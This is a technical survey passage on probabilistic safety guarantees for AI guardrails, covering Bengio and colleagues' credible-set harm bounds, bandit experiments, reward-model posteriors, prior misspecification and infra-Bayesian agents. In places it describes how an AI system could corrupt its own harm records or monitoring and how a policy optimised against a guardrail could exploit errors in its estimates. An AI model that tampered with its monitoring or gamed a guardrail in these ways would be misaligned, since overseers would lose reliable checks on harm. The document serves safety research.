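The sum runs only over observations that are possible under the truth, and M(z) adds up to at most 1 over those observations. A process that never rises on average is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If W could reach that multiple with probability greater than δ, an investor could expect a profit from buying at the start and selling when the price reached it.

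It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all times simultaneously,

P(τ* | data) ≥ δ · P(τ*)

For a prior weight of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.01. No higher floor is possible in general. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, and the first observation has probability 5% under the truth and 100% under its only rival. The two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the weight of the truth drops to 0.000505 and stays there, just above the floor of 0.0005.

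### From the floor to a bound on harm

The guardrail can now ignore any theory whose posterior weight is too low to be the truth. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ · P(τ*), this credible set contains the truth at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest that any theory in the set assigns.

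Consider four theories:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | In the set at α = 0.05? | In the set at α = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | No | Yes |

The posterior average is 0.034. The credible-set bound is 0.05 at α = 0.05 and 0.90 at α = 0.01. With δ = 0.1, the 0.05 bound requires the true theory to have had a prior weight above 0.5, while the 0.90 bound requires only a weight above 0.1. At most one theory can start with more than half the weight, so the 0.05 bound is justified only if the developer's initial favourite was correct.

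A simpler bound divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by δ · P(τ*). In the example, the largest product is 0.018, from theory D. If the truth had a prior weight of 0.25 and δ were 0.1, this bound would be 0.72, whereas the credible set would exclude D and give 0.05. With a prior weight of 0.1, the simpler bound would be 1.8, which is vacuous.

The guarantee holds for every response at every moment with a single δ. A policy that searches for responses the guardrail accepts therefore does not weaken the guarantee, provided the guardrail computes the posterior exactly.

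### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In each episode an agent made up to 25 pulls, choosing one of 10 arms each time. Ten yes-or-no features described each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features raised the average payout. The agent started by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. If a payout exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly equal to the best arm's average payout, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.

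Each guardrail rejected an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail given the true theory kept deaths near zero at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1 it allowed many deaths, since an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. A guardrail based on the posterior average also prevented deaths at strict thresholds. At looser ones the agent died often, and it generally earned less than with the guardrail given the true theory.

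The credible-set guardrail's behavior depended strongly on α. It rejected almost every arm when α was near 0, which kept both deaths and reward low, but rejected few arms when α was near 1, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at the 0.1 threshold early deaths eventually reduced reward. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as conservative as the credible set at low α, although the experiment violated its assumptions.

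The true list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee at δ = 0.1 needs α below about 0.0001. That is close to the end of the scale where the guardrail rejected nearly everything. For any α above 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee.

A separate test, with no rejections or deaths, measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the estimates at large α were usually too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

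### When the record of harm is wrong

The learner sees records of harm, which may differ from the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which H means that harm occurred and another in which H means that someone recorded harm. As long as harm is recorded correctly, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay at their prior value. If the recording fails, the data match the second theory, and the learner loses confidence in the first, which is the one the developer wanted.

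Annotators' labels are records of this kind. Suppose annotators notice a subtle form of dangerous advice only 10% of the time. A theory in which labels track actual harm might predict that annotators mark this advice harmful 90% of the time. Each "harmless" label then multiplies that theory's odds by 0.1/0.9, so five of them reduce the odds by a factor of about 59,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to set α small enough that the credible set is likely to contain both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the record is a harm under the intended theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. This could stop an AI system from corrupting its own monitoring, but it doesn't help when annotators overlooked a kind of harm from the start.

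### Candidate reward functions as theories

The credible-set bound could be applied to the company's cost model by treating the annotators' comparisons as the observations. Each theory would combine a candidate cost function with a rule for how annotators choose, such as the Bradley–Terry model. If a response is harmful exactly when its true cost is above 0, each candidate gives it a harm probability of 0 or 1. The guardrail then releases a response only if every candidate in the credible set assigns it a cost of 0 or less.

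If the set contains the truth, every released response is harmless by the true standard. The company's policy claim would then follow for any policy, even one optimised against the guardrail. The method resembles the pessimism that Huang and colleagues, among others, apply to whole policies, but it evaluates one response at a time.

Such a guardrail is useful only if the data rule out overcautious candidates. Suppose two cost functions agree except about one kind of response. The true function scores that kind 2 points above the alternative in each pair, and the rival scores it 2 points below. Each comparison involving such a response adds 1.5 nats of evidence against the rival on average. If such responses appear in 1 in 10,000 comparisons, the company's 50,000 comparisons contain about five, which reduces the rival's odds by a factor of about 2,000.

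That may not be enough if the list of candidates is long. In the 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggested a description-length prior like those used in PAC-Bayes bounds. A true cost function that takes 1,000 bits to describe would have a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. At δ = 0.1, α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰². Excluding a rival with the same prior weight would take about 695 nats of evidence, or 460 informative comparisons. If 1 in 10,000 comparisons is informative, that means 4.6 million comparisons in all.

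Comparisons can never eliminate a candidate that adds the same amount to every cost. As long as a version shifted up by 5 stays in the set, the guardrail blocks every response whose unshifted cost is above −5. The theorem for dependent data still holds because it allows theories with identical predictions, but the company needs absolute labels to make the guardrail less cautious.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, all of which affect a reward-model version:

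- Simple theories that fit any amount of data may treat harmless actions as harmful. Demonstrations of safe behaviour from a mentor might limit this overcaution.
- Exact posteriors take too much computation. They suggest training a neural network to estimate them.
- The guardrail has to find the most cautious plausible theory each time it checks an action.
- A complete theory of the data may be too large to handle, so the bounds would need to work with partial explanations.
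- Someone has to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into a variable with definite probabilities.
- The estimates will contain errors, and an agent might learn to exploit them.

### Loss bounds from sampled rewards

An older line of work uses a posterior over reward functions to bound a policy's loss relative to the best policy. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an expert's demonstrations and use the Boltzmann-rational model of choice, with c in place of β as the measure of the expert's reliability. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the loss.

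1. A random-walk algorithm called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, the developer computes the policy's loss, which is the best possible return minus the policy's own.
3. The developer sorts the losses and reports the one at position Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up. Here q is the chosen quantile and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

The result is an upper bound on the q-quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value at risk. For 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, the bound is the 961st smallest loss. The 95% confidence covers only the error from using 1,000 samples in place of the whole posterior. Up to 5% of the posterior can lie above the quantile, and the bound does not account for how large the losses there are. In the four-theory example, the 95th percentile of the harm probability is 0.05 and the 99th is 0.90.

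If the true reward is drawn at random from the prior, the exact 95th percentile covers the true loss at least 95% of the time on average, but coverage may be lower for a particular true reward. The credible-set bound instead holds for any fixed true reward with enough prior weight.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random navigation tasks, each on a 9 × 9 grid with eight kinds of terrain. With a single demonstration, the 95th-percentile bound on the loss averaged 0.94. An earlier Hoeffding-type bound gave 143, even though no policy in these tasks can lose more than 10. That bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The true loss was within the new 95th-percentile bound in 98% of trials and within the 99th-percentile bound in all of them. However, the true rewards were drawn at random from the family that the prior covered, so the tests do not show how the bounds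 perform with a poor prior.

The bound failed when the assumed reliability, c, was too high. In one test the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but with c = 50 the bound often fell below the true loss. When two actions differ in value by 0.1, c = 50 implies that the demonstrator is 148 times as likely to choose the better one, so a single mistake counts as strong evidence for a false reward.

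In a driving simulation, the method ranked three policies correctly from one safe demonstration. It gave loss bounds of 0.85 for a policy that never crashed, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on how often each feature occurred ranked the safe policy last, because it kept to the right-hand lane and the demonstrator did not.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose queries that aim to reduce the learned policy's value at risk. For a language model, the main obstacle is computing the best possible return, which would require optimising a new policy for every sampled reward. Bounding the average cost of a fixed policy would take much less computation, because the developer would only have to score the same responses with each sampled cost function.

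### An approximate posterior for language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian reward inference to language models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They trained each model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and paired its outputs with the original model's. They then tried to recover the reward from these pairs. The candidate rewards are linear in fixed features of the text, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a Bradley–Terry likelihood. The method estimates uncertainty but does not bound harm or loss.

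The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They process the data in five rounds and use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. For their 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the posterior narrowed in every round and accuracy improved.

They interpret narrowing as evidence that the data are resolving the ambiguity about the reward, and widening as a sign of conflicting data. But the best-fitting bell curves cannot widen. For a feature that differs by d within a pair, and with the temperature set to 1, they satisfy

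1 / (new variance) = 1 / (old variance) + sum over pairs of d² · (average of p(1 − p))

where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The added term is never negative. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ by 1 in a single feature and the prior variance is 1. If the labels split 500–500, the variance falls to about 0.004. If all the labels agree, it falls only to about 0.16, because confident predictions make p(1 − p) small. Conflicting data therefore narrow this posterior more than consistent data do.

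Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a response's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model, because the variance is a weighted sum of squared features and so grows with distance from the average response whatever the labels are.

The evidence from policy training is more useful. A policy trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off. Policies trained on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the true reward. But training used only the average of the posterior, and later rounds had seen more data, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of lower uncertainty from that of a better average.

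### Whether approximation preserves the guarantee

The credible-set bound can still hold with an approximate posterior if the size of the approximation error is known. If the approximate posterior gives every theory at least a tenth of its exact weight, dividing α by 10 restores the guarantee. Without such a factor, the set may exclude the true theory without anyone noticing. For example, 1,000 independent samples from a posterior have a 90% chance of missing a theory with a weight of 0.0001, and the bandit experiment needed to keep theories with weights about that small.

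Independent bell curves can fail badly where the data carry no information. Suppose a reward has two weights with prior variance 1, and the two features always rise and fall together in the training pairs. The data pin down the sum of the weights with a precision of 100 but carry no information about their difference. If a new response's reward equals that difference, the exact posterior gives it a standard deviation of 1.41 and a 36% chance of being below −0.5. The independent bell curves give a standard deviation of 0.14 and a chance of 0.02%. A guardrail built on them would release the response, and a policy optimised against the guardrail would tend to produce more responses like it.

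### A predictor trained to match the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety argument on an approximate posterior from the outset. It proposes a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The Predictor's training must never reward it for the effects its answers have on the world.

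The paper handles approximation error with a margin. If the Predictor's estimates are within 0.0004 of the exact posterior, a guardrail with a limit of 0.001 can release responses with estimates below 0.0006. But the paper assumes that training makes the estimates this accurate, and it assumes this only for most of the queries that arise in use. The Predictor may remain overconfident on rare queries, as the paper acknowledges, and an optimised policy could make those queries common.

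Even a perfect Predictor would not reproduce the credible-set bound, because the exact posterior averages over theories. In the four-theory example, it would output a harm probability of 0.034 even if theory D were true and the actual probability were 0.90. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety result is relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

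The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose guarded use raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, as measured by the exact posterior:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The 2026 paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

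The case for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single blind spot for one style of manipulation could cause all the errors, and if 1 Predictor in 100 had it, the share would be 1%. Reward models often have such blind spots, so an estimate that assumes independent errors is of little use for them.

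The argument also requires that the ideal guardrail, with access to the exact posterior, keeps the total risk within the allowed limit. Checking answers one at a time doesn't ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. The paper proves, without any assumption about C_bad, that the deployed system is safe in the limit if this condition holds and the Predictor converges to the posterior. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, calls the whole argument a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

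Part of the design bears directly on the harm-recording problem. The training data would record that an annotator marked a response harmless, and the Predictor would treat whether the response is harmless as a separate, unobserved fact, so the label would not automatically count as the truth. The Predictor would still have to infer how often annotators miss harm. The 2026 paper assumes, subject to future testing, that with enough data, underlying facts such as whether a response is harmless will be central to the explanations with the highest posterior probability.

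## How the choice of prior changes what a guarantee is worth

PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian harm bounds both start from a prior, but a poor prior affects them differently. It makes a PAC-Bayes bound looser, which the company can see because it calculates the penalty itself.

A poor prior can invalidate a Bayesian bound, and the calculation may show no sign of the problem. The credible-set guarantee holds only if α, the cutoff for ignoring a theory, is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Nobody can look up that weight, because nobody knows which theory is true. If the developer believes the weight is 0.2 and it is actually zero, the guardrail still produces a harm estimate, but the theorem no longer applies to that estimate.

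### Mixing ten priors

A developer who cannot choose among ten priors can average them. The mixture gives every network at least a tenth of the weight that any one of the ten gives it, so the KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes penalty is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, more than under the best of the ten:

penalty ≤ √( (KL under the best prior + ln 10 + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

With 100,000 comparisons and a network described in 1,000 bits, the penalty rises from 0.0595 to 0.0596. The developer gets almost the full benefit of the best prior without knowing in advance which one it is.

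The mixture also protects a Bayesian guarantee, which now holds if any of the ten priors gives the truth enough weight. But the resulting bound on harm can be looser. Suppose one prior gives the true theory a weight of 0.6 and the other nine give it none. With δ = 0.1, a company that happened to choose that prior could set α just below 0.06, while the mixture requires α to be just below 0.006. In the four-theory example from the previous section, with the same posterior weights in both cases, the smaller α lets theory D into the set and raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.90.

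More data can remove this extra caution if the data distinguish the theories. Excluding a rival that appears only in the same prior as the truth takes 2.3 more nats of evidence. If all ten priors include the rival, it takes 4.6 more nats, because mixing the priors dilutes the truth's weight but not the rival's. At 1.5 nats per informative comparison, that is two or three more informative comparisons. If 1 in 10,000 comparisons is informative, getting them takes 15,000 to 30,000 more comparisons in total. If no comparison can distinguish the rival from the truth, the caution is permanent.

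### Claims that average over the prior

Some Bayesian claims hold only on average over the theories that might be true. For example, the coverage of Brown and Niekum's loss bound is guaranteed only if the true reward is a random draw from the prior. Such claims depend on the whole prior, not just on the weight of one theory.

Let P be the developer's prior and P′ the frequencies with which the theories actually turn out to be true. The total variation distance ε between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of theories. Let f(τ) be the probability that some procedure fails when theory τ is true. Then

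| average of f under P − average of f under P′ | ≤ ε

The failure probability under P′ minus the failure probability under P is the sum of (P′(τ) − P(τ)) · f(τ) over all theories. Because f lies between 0 and 1, this sum reaches its maximum, ε, when the procedure always fails under the theories that P weights less than P′ does and never fails under the others. Tightening this bound requires knowing under which theories the procedure fails.

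Suppose a company calculates an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If its prior is off by 0.01 in total variation, the actual rate could be as high as 101 in 10,000. To be sure that the rate is at most 2 in 10,000, the company needs a prior that is right to within 0.0001.

Learning a prior that precisely is rarely feasible. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that estimates the prior from a long series of similar tasks. In the simplest case, each task offers k options that each give either a reward or nothing, and C · k² · ln(k/δ)/ε² past tasks are enough, where C depends on the true prior. For ten options, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.0001, this comes to C times 53 billion tasks. A company with one cost model and one population of users has no series of similar tasks to learn from.

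A bounded density ratio is easier to use. If no theory is more than c times as likely under P′ as under P, the average failure rate under P′ is at most c times the rate under P. If P is an equal mixture of ten priors, c = 10 for each of them, so a procedure that fails at most once in 100,000 times under the mixture fails at most once in 10,000 times under each prior.

### Decisions under a wrong prior

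A guardrail or an assistant makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it learns next. Simchowitz and colleagues measure how errors in the prior build up in this situation. They study Thompson sampling, which draws one theory at random from the posterior and takes the option that is best under that theory. Over H decisions, using a wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

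2 · H² · ε · B

where ε is the total variation distance between the priors and B is the largest possible gap in average reward between two options. The proof has three steps:

1. After any number of observations, the two posteriors still differ by at most 2ε on average.
2. The choice at each step therefore differs with probability at most 2ε, and the whole sequence of choices differs with probability at most 2Hε.
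3. A different sequence costs at most B per decision, or BH in total.

With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss over ten decisions is at most 2 points out of a possible 10. Over 50 decisions the limit is 50 points, which is the total possible loss. The loss itself can grow with H², because Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which it is about H²ε/2 when ε is small and the options greatly outnumber the decisions.

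The result applies only to algorithms whose choices change only slightly when the posterior changes slightly. Simchowitz and colleagues give a counterexample, an algorithm that always picks a certain option if the prior gives any weight to a theory under which that option is best. The result also doesn't cover the credible-set guardrail, because a theory that barely crosses the cutoff can change the guardrail's decision from release to refusal.

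*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) measures the error in the prior by KL divergence instead. With k options and T decisions, Thompson sampling's average shortfall per decision, compared with always taking the best option, is at most

√( k · ln k / (2T) ) + √( k · D / 2 )

where D is the KL divergence of the true prior from the assumed one, for each option. For ten options and D = 0.001, the terms are 0.034 and 0.071 after 10,000 decisions, and 0.003 and 0.071 after a million. The part due to the wrong prior does not shrink. The paper supports this with an example in which the shortfall per decision stays constant, and *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) also derives a penalty that persists.

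Enough data overcome any prior that gives the truth some weight, provided the problem stays fixed as the number of decisions, T, grows. The worst-case results don't contradict this, because they allow the problem to change with T, so that the truth can have less and less prior weight. Liu and Li showed in 2016 that the total shortfall can grow as √(T/ρ), where ρ is the prior weight of the truth. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over 10,000 decisions can reach 1,000 points when ρ = 0.01 and all 10,000 points when ρ = 0.0001.

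The errors persist because the learner gets no data about options it never tries. A guardrail has the same problem with the responses it blocks. If its prior wrongly treats a kind of medical answer as dangerous, users never see those answers, so no evidence from use can show that they are harmless. The company can correct the error by having people label a sample of blocked responses. If the prior instead wrongly treats harmful answers as safe, the guardrail releases them, and the evidence against the prior may come only from the harm they do.

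### When no theory in the class is true

Bengio and colleagues point out that if the class of theories does not contain the truth and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. These theories best predict the data as a whole, but they can be badly wrong about rare harms.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 responses is of a dangerous kind that annotators mark as harmful 90% of the time, and they mark 1% of ordinary responses as harmful. The class contains two theories, both false:

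| Theory | Predicted rate for ordinary responses | Predicted rate for dangerous responses | KL divergence from the truth, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 0.0031 |
| B | 1% | 10% | 0.0002 |

Theory B is closer to the truth because its large error affects so few responses. If the two theories start with equal weight, the odds after 10,000 responses typically favour B by several trillion to one. The credible set then contains only B, and the guardrail estimates a 10% risk of harm for responses whose actual risk is 90%.

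The proof of Bengio and colleagues' theorem also gives a weaker guarantee when the class of theories nearly contains the truth, a case the theorem itself does not cover. Suppose some theory τ′ in the class always gives the observed data at least e^(−c) times their true probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of τ′ never falls below δ · e^(−c) · P(τ′). If τ′ also does not underestimate harm, the credible-set bound holds with α divided by e^c.

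This fallback weakens quickly as data accumulate. Over 50,000 comparisons, a theory whose predicted probabilities are never more than 0.01% too low has c = 5, so α must be about 150 times smaller. If the probabilities can be up to 1% too low, c is about 500 and α must be more than 10²⁰⁰ times smaller, which would keep almost every theory in the set.

### Whether checking the assumption is circular

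A 2026 essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the realizability assumption makes the harm bound circular. Verifying the assumption requires showing that the class contains a theory that correctly models every detail of the world relevant to harm. For a system deployed across open-ended domains, the essay regards this as equivalent to showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that if the class contains no such theory, the guarantee does not hold even approximately.

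The argument identifies the hardest part of the problem but overstates the circularity. Knowing that one of a million theories is correct is much less than knowing which one, and the theorem shows how to get from the first to the second. A developer can also make realizability more plausible by adding theories, though this leads to more caution. If no theory is exactly correct but one is close, the fallback derived above can still provide some guarantee, although it helps little after 50,000 comparisons.

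The other side of the dispute argues that a conditional theorem is useful because it isolates the assumption on which safety depends, so people can test it. The essay partly agrees, crediting Bengio and colleagues with making the remaining work well-posed. One such test compares the theories in the class with an outside predictor fixed before the data arrive. If the true theory is in the class, there is at most a 1% chance that the outside predictor ever gives the data more than 100 times the probability that each theory in the class gives them. This follows from the same inequality as the harm bound. If it happens, the company can reject realizability with 99% confidence.

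In the example with theories A and B, a predictor that had both rates right would gain 0.00018 nats per response over theory B. It would typically need about 26,000 responses, two or three of them dangerous, to lead theory B by a factor of 100.

But the test can only refute realizability, and only if someone thinks of a better predictor and the error affects the data. If annotators overlook a kind of harm, a theory that also overlooks it will predict their labels perfectly. The essay's objection still holds for this part of the assumption, because the company needs evidence about harm from another source.

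### Theories that leave part of the world open

As a repair, Bengio and colleagues suggest bounds based on partial explanations, which might remove the need for a single theory that models everything. Kosoy and Pathak study a precise version of this idea in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Each of their hypotheses assigns every action a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. For example, a hypothesis might put the rate of harm from a certain kind of answer between 2% and 5%, without specifying what determines the rate within that range. The hypothesis is true if the actual rate always stays in the range.

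Kosoy and Pathak also explain why complete theories are especially hard to supply when the environment contains other agents. A learner may assume that its opponent's strategy belongs to some class, but the strategy that does well against every member of that class may lie outside the class. In that case, two such learners cannot both be right about each other. Users who adapt to a guardrail create a similar difficulty, because a complete theory of their behaviour would have to include the guardrail.

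In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, an adversary picks the true hypothesis and then, in each round, any distribution that the hypothesis allows. The learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices, and who takes the action with the best worst-case reward. When linear equations link actions to average outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. They also prove that several small generalisations of this setting are NP-hard.

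A small average shortfall does not guarantee safety. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler warm-up algorithm is deliberately optimistic, so it tries actions it has little information about, and a single such trial could be catastrophic. Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) bounds only the expected shortfall and leaves a high-probability bound to future work.

Supervised learning has a similar unfinished result. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sketches an error bound for data drawn from an unknown member of a credal set. The classical proof relies on the best-fitting function making no training errors. This is no longer guaranteed in the credal setting, so the paper adds an assumption.

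### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism builds a full theory of learning and decision on sets of this kind. Its agent averages over uncertainty to which it can attach probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, which is called Knightian uncertainty. Suppose one option pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, and nobody knows what sets the rates. The agent always takes the second option, which guarantees 40%, even if the first has paid better so far. When the agent updates, it still counts the value of outcomes that the data have ruled out, so that new observations do not make it abandon a plan that was best at the start.

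Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, one of two options gave 1 point 70% of the time, and the other gave 1 point 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated the risk as Knightian uncertainty, without assigning it a single probability.

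| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the Bayesian agent with the right prior and avoided most of the catastrophes of the one with the wrong prior. To do this, it gave up 0.4 points on nearly every choice in mostly safe worlds.

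A less extreme prior would have helped the Bayesian agent too. The reported shortfalls imply that choosing the trapped option loses 9.6 points on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which option gave more points would therefore have avoided the trapped one whenever it thought the probability of a risky world was above 4%. The test also doesn't show what happens when the true theory is missing from an agent's class, because every agent's class included both kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only finite outcomes, small classes and decisions without a changing state, so it is far from applicable to a language model's reward.

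### Sets of priors and slower updating

A developer can also keep ordinary theories and use a set of priors. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) starts from a finite list of priors and a finite list of likelihoods, the rules that connect a theory to the data. It applies Bayes' rule to every pairing of a prior with a likelihood, and the resulting posteriors generate a credal set. The developer can then report the worst answer in the set.

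The set of priors has to be limited. The same paper discusses the objection that a set wide enough to express complete ignorance can make learning from data impossible, and recommends narrower sets. For the cost model C, a set containing every possible prior would include one that puts nearly all its weight on a theory that fits the data and classifies the next response as harmful, so the worst-case probability of harm would be close to 1 for every response.

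Snell and Griffiths bound the posterior probability that the average loss on a fixed distribution exceeds a limit. Their bound holds for every prior over loss distributions, so a developer does not have to choose one. They treat any loss between two observed values as equal to the larger value, and any loss above the highest observed value as the maximum possible loss. For 4,000 test cases with no failures, their bound on the failure rate at 95% probability is 0.075%, the same as the zero-failure bound from held-out testing. The bound can hold for every prior because test cases provide evidence about an average, though they may provide none about a single unusual response.

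A different repair makes the learner update more slowly. To compute a fractional posterior, the learner raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) studies Thompson sampling with such posteriors. In the example with theories A and B, η = 0.1 reduces the odds in favor of B after 10,000 responses from trillions to 1 to about 19 to 1. Theory A keeps a weight of 5%, so a guardrail with α = 0.01 would still use A's 90% estimate of harm.

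Updating more slowly, with a fractional posterior, keeps the credible-set guarantee when the truth is in the class, because the reciprocal of the truth's weight still never rises on average. It also makes the fallback for near misses much stronger by replacing e^c with e^(ηc). With η = 0.1, the factor of 150 falls to 1.6. But excluding an overcautious theory then takes ten times as much data. Slower updating also only delays convergence on the wrong theory, and after 100,000 responses theory B is again ahead by trillions to one.

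### Simplicity priors and reward inference

Priors that favour short descriptions seem to avoid an arbitrary choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails when the aim is to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Many pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

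- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that always minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

Each degenerate pair of planner and reward takes only slightly more bits to describe than the behaviour itself. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language. Whatever the true pair is, reversing both its planner and its reward gives another explanation of about the same length.

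Reversal also works in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators usually choose the response they value less, and their reward is −r. The probability that they choose y⁺ is

σ( −[ −r(y⁺) + r(y⁻) ] ) = σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

Annotators with reward −r who tend to choose what they disvalue would produce the same comparisons, with the same probabilities, as ordinary annotators with reward r, so no number of comparisons can change the relative odds of the two explanations. If a credible set contains both, every response with a non-zero cost is harmful under one of them, and the guardrail blocks it. Developers avoid this by assuming that annotators tend to choose what they value, which is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The assumption is sensible, but it does not follow from the data or from a preference for simpler explanations.

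Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, citing the detail of human biases and disagreement about what counts as rational. This may be false if the shortest way to generate human behaviour is to simulate something like real preferences and real biases. A critic could add that, by similar reasoning, we couldn't use simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions. Neither objection solves the problem of the reversed pair, because a short proof shows that its length is similar to the reasonable pair's.

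PAC-Bayes bounds do not have this problem, because they cover only how well a model predicts the annotators' choices, and both explanations predict the same choices. This also means the bounds cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

Even a universal prior, which weights each theory by the length of its shortest program, depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes that length by at most the length of a translation program, which can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which the desired pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code.

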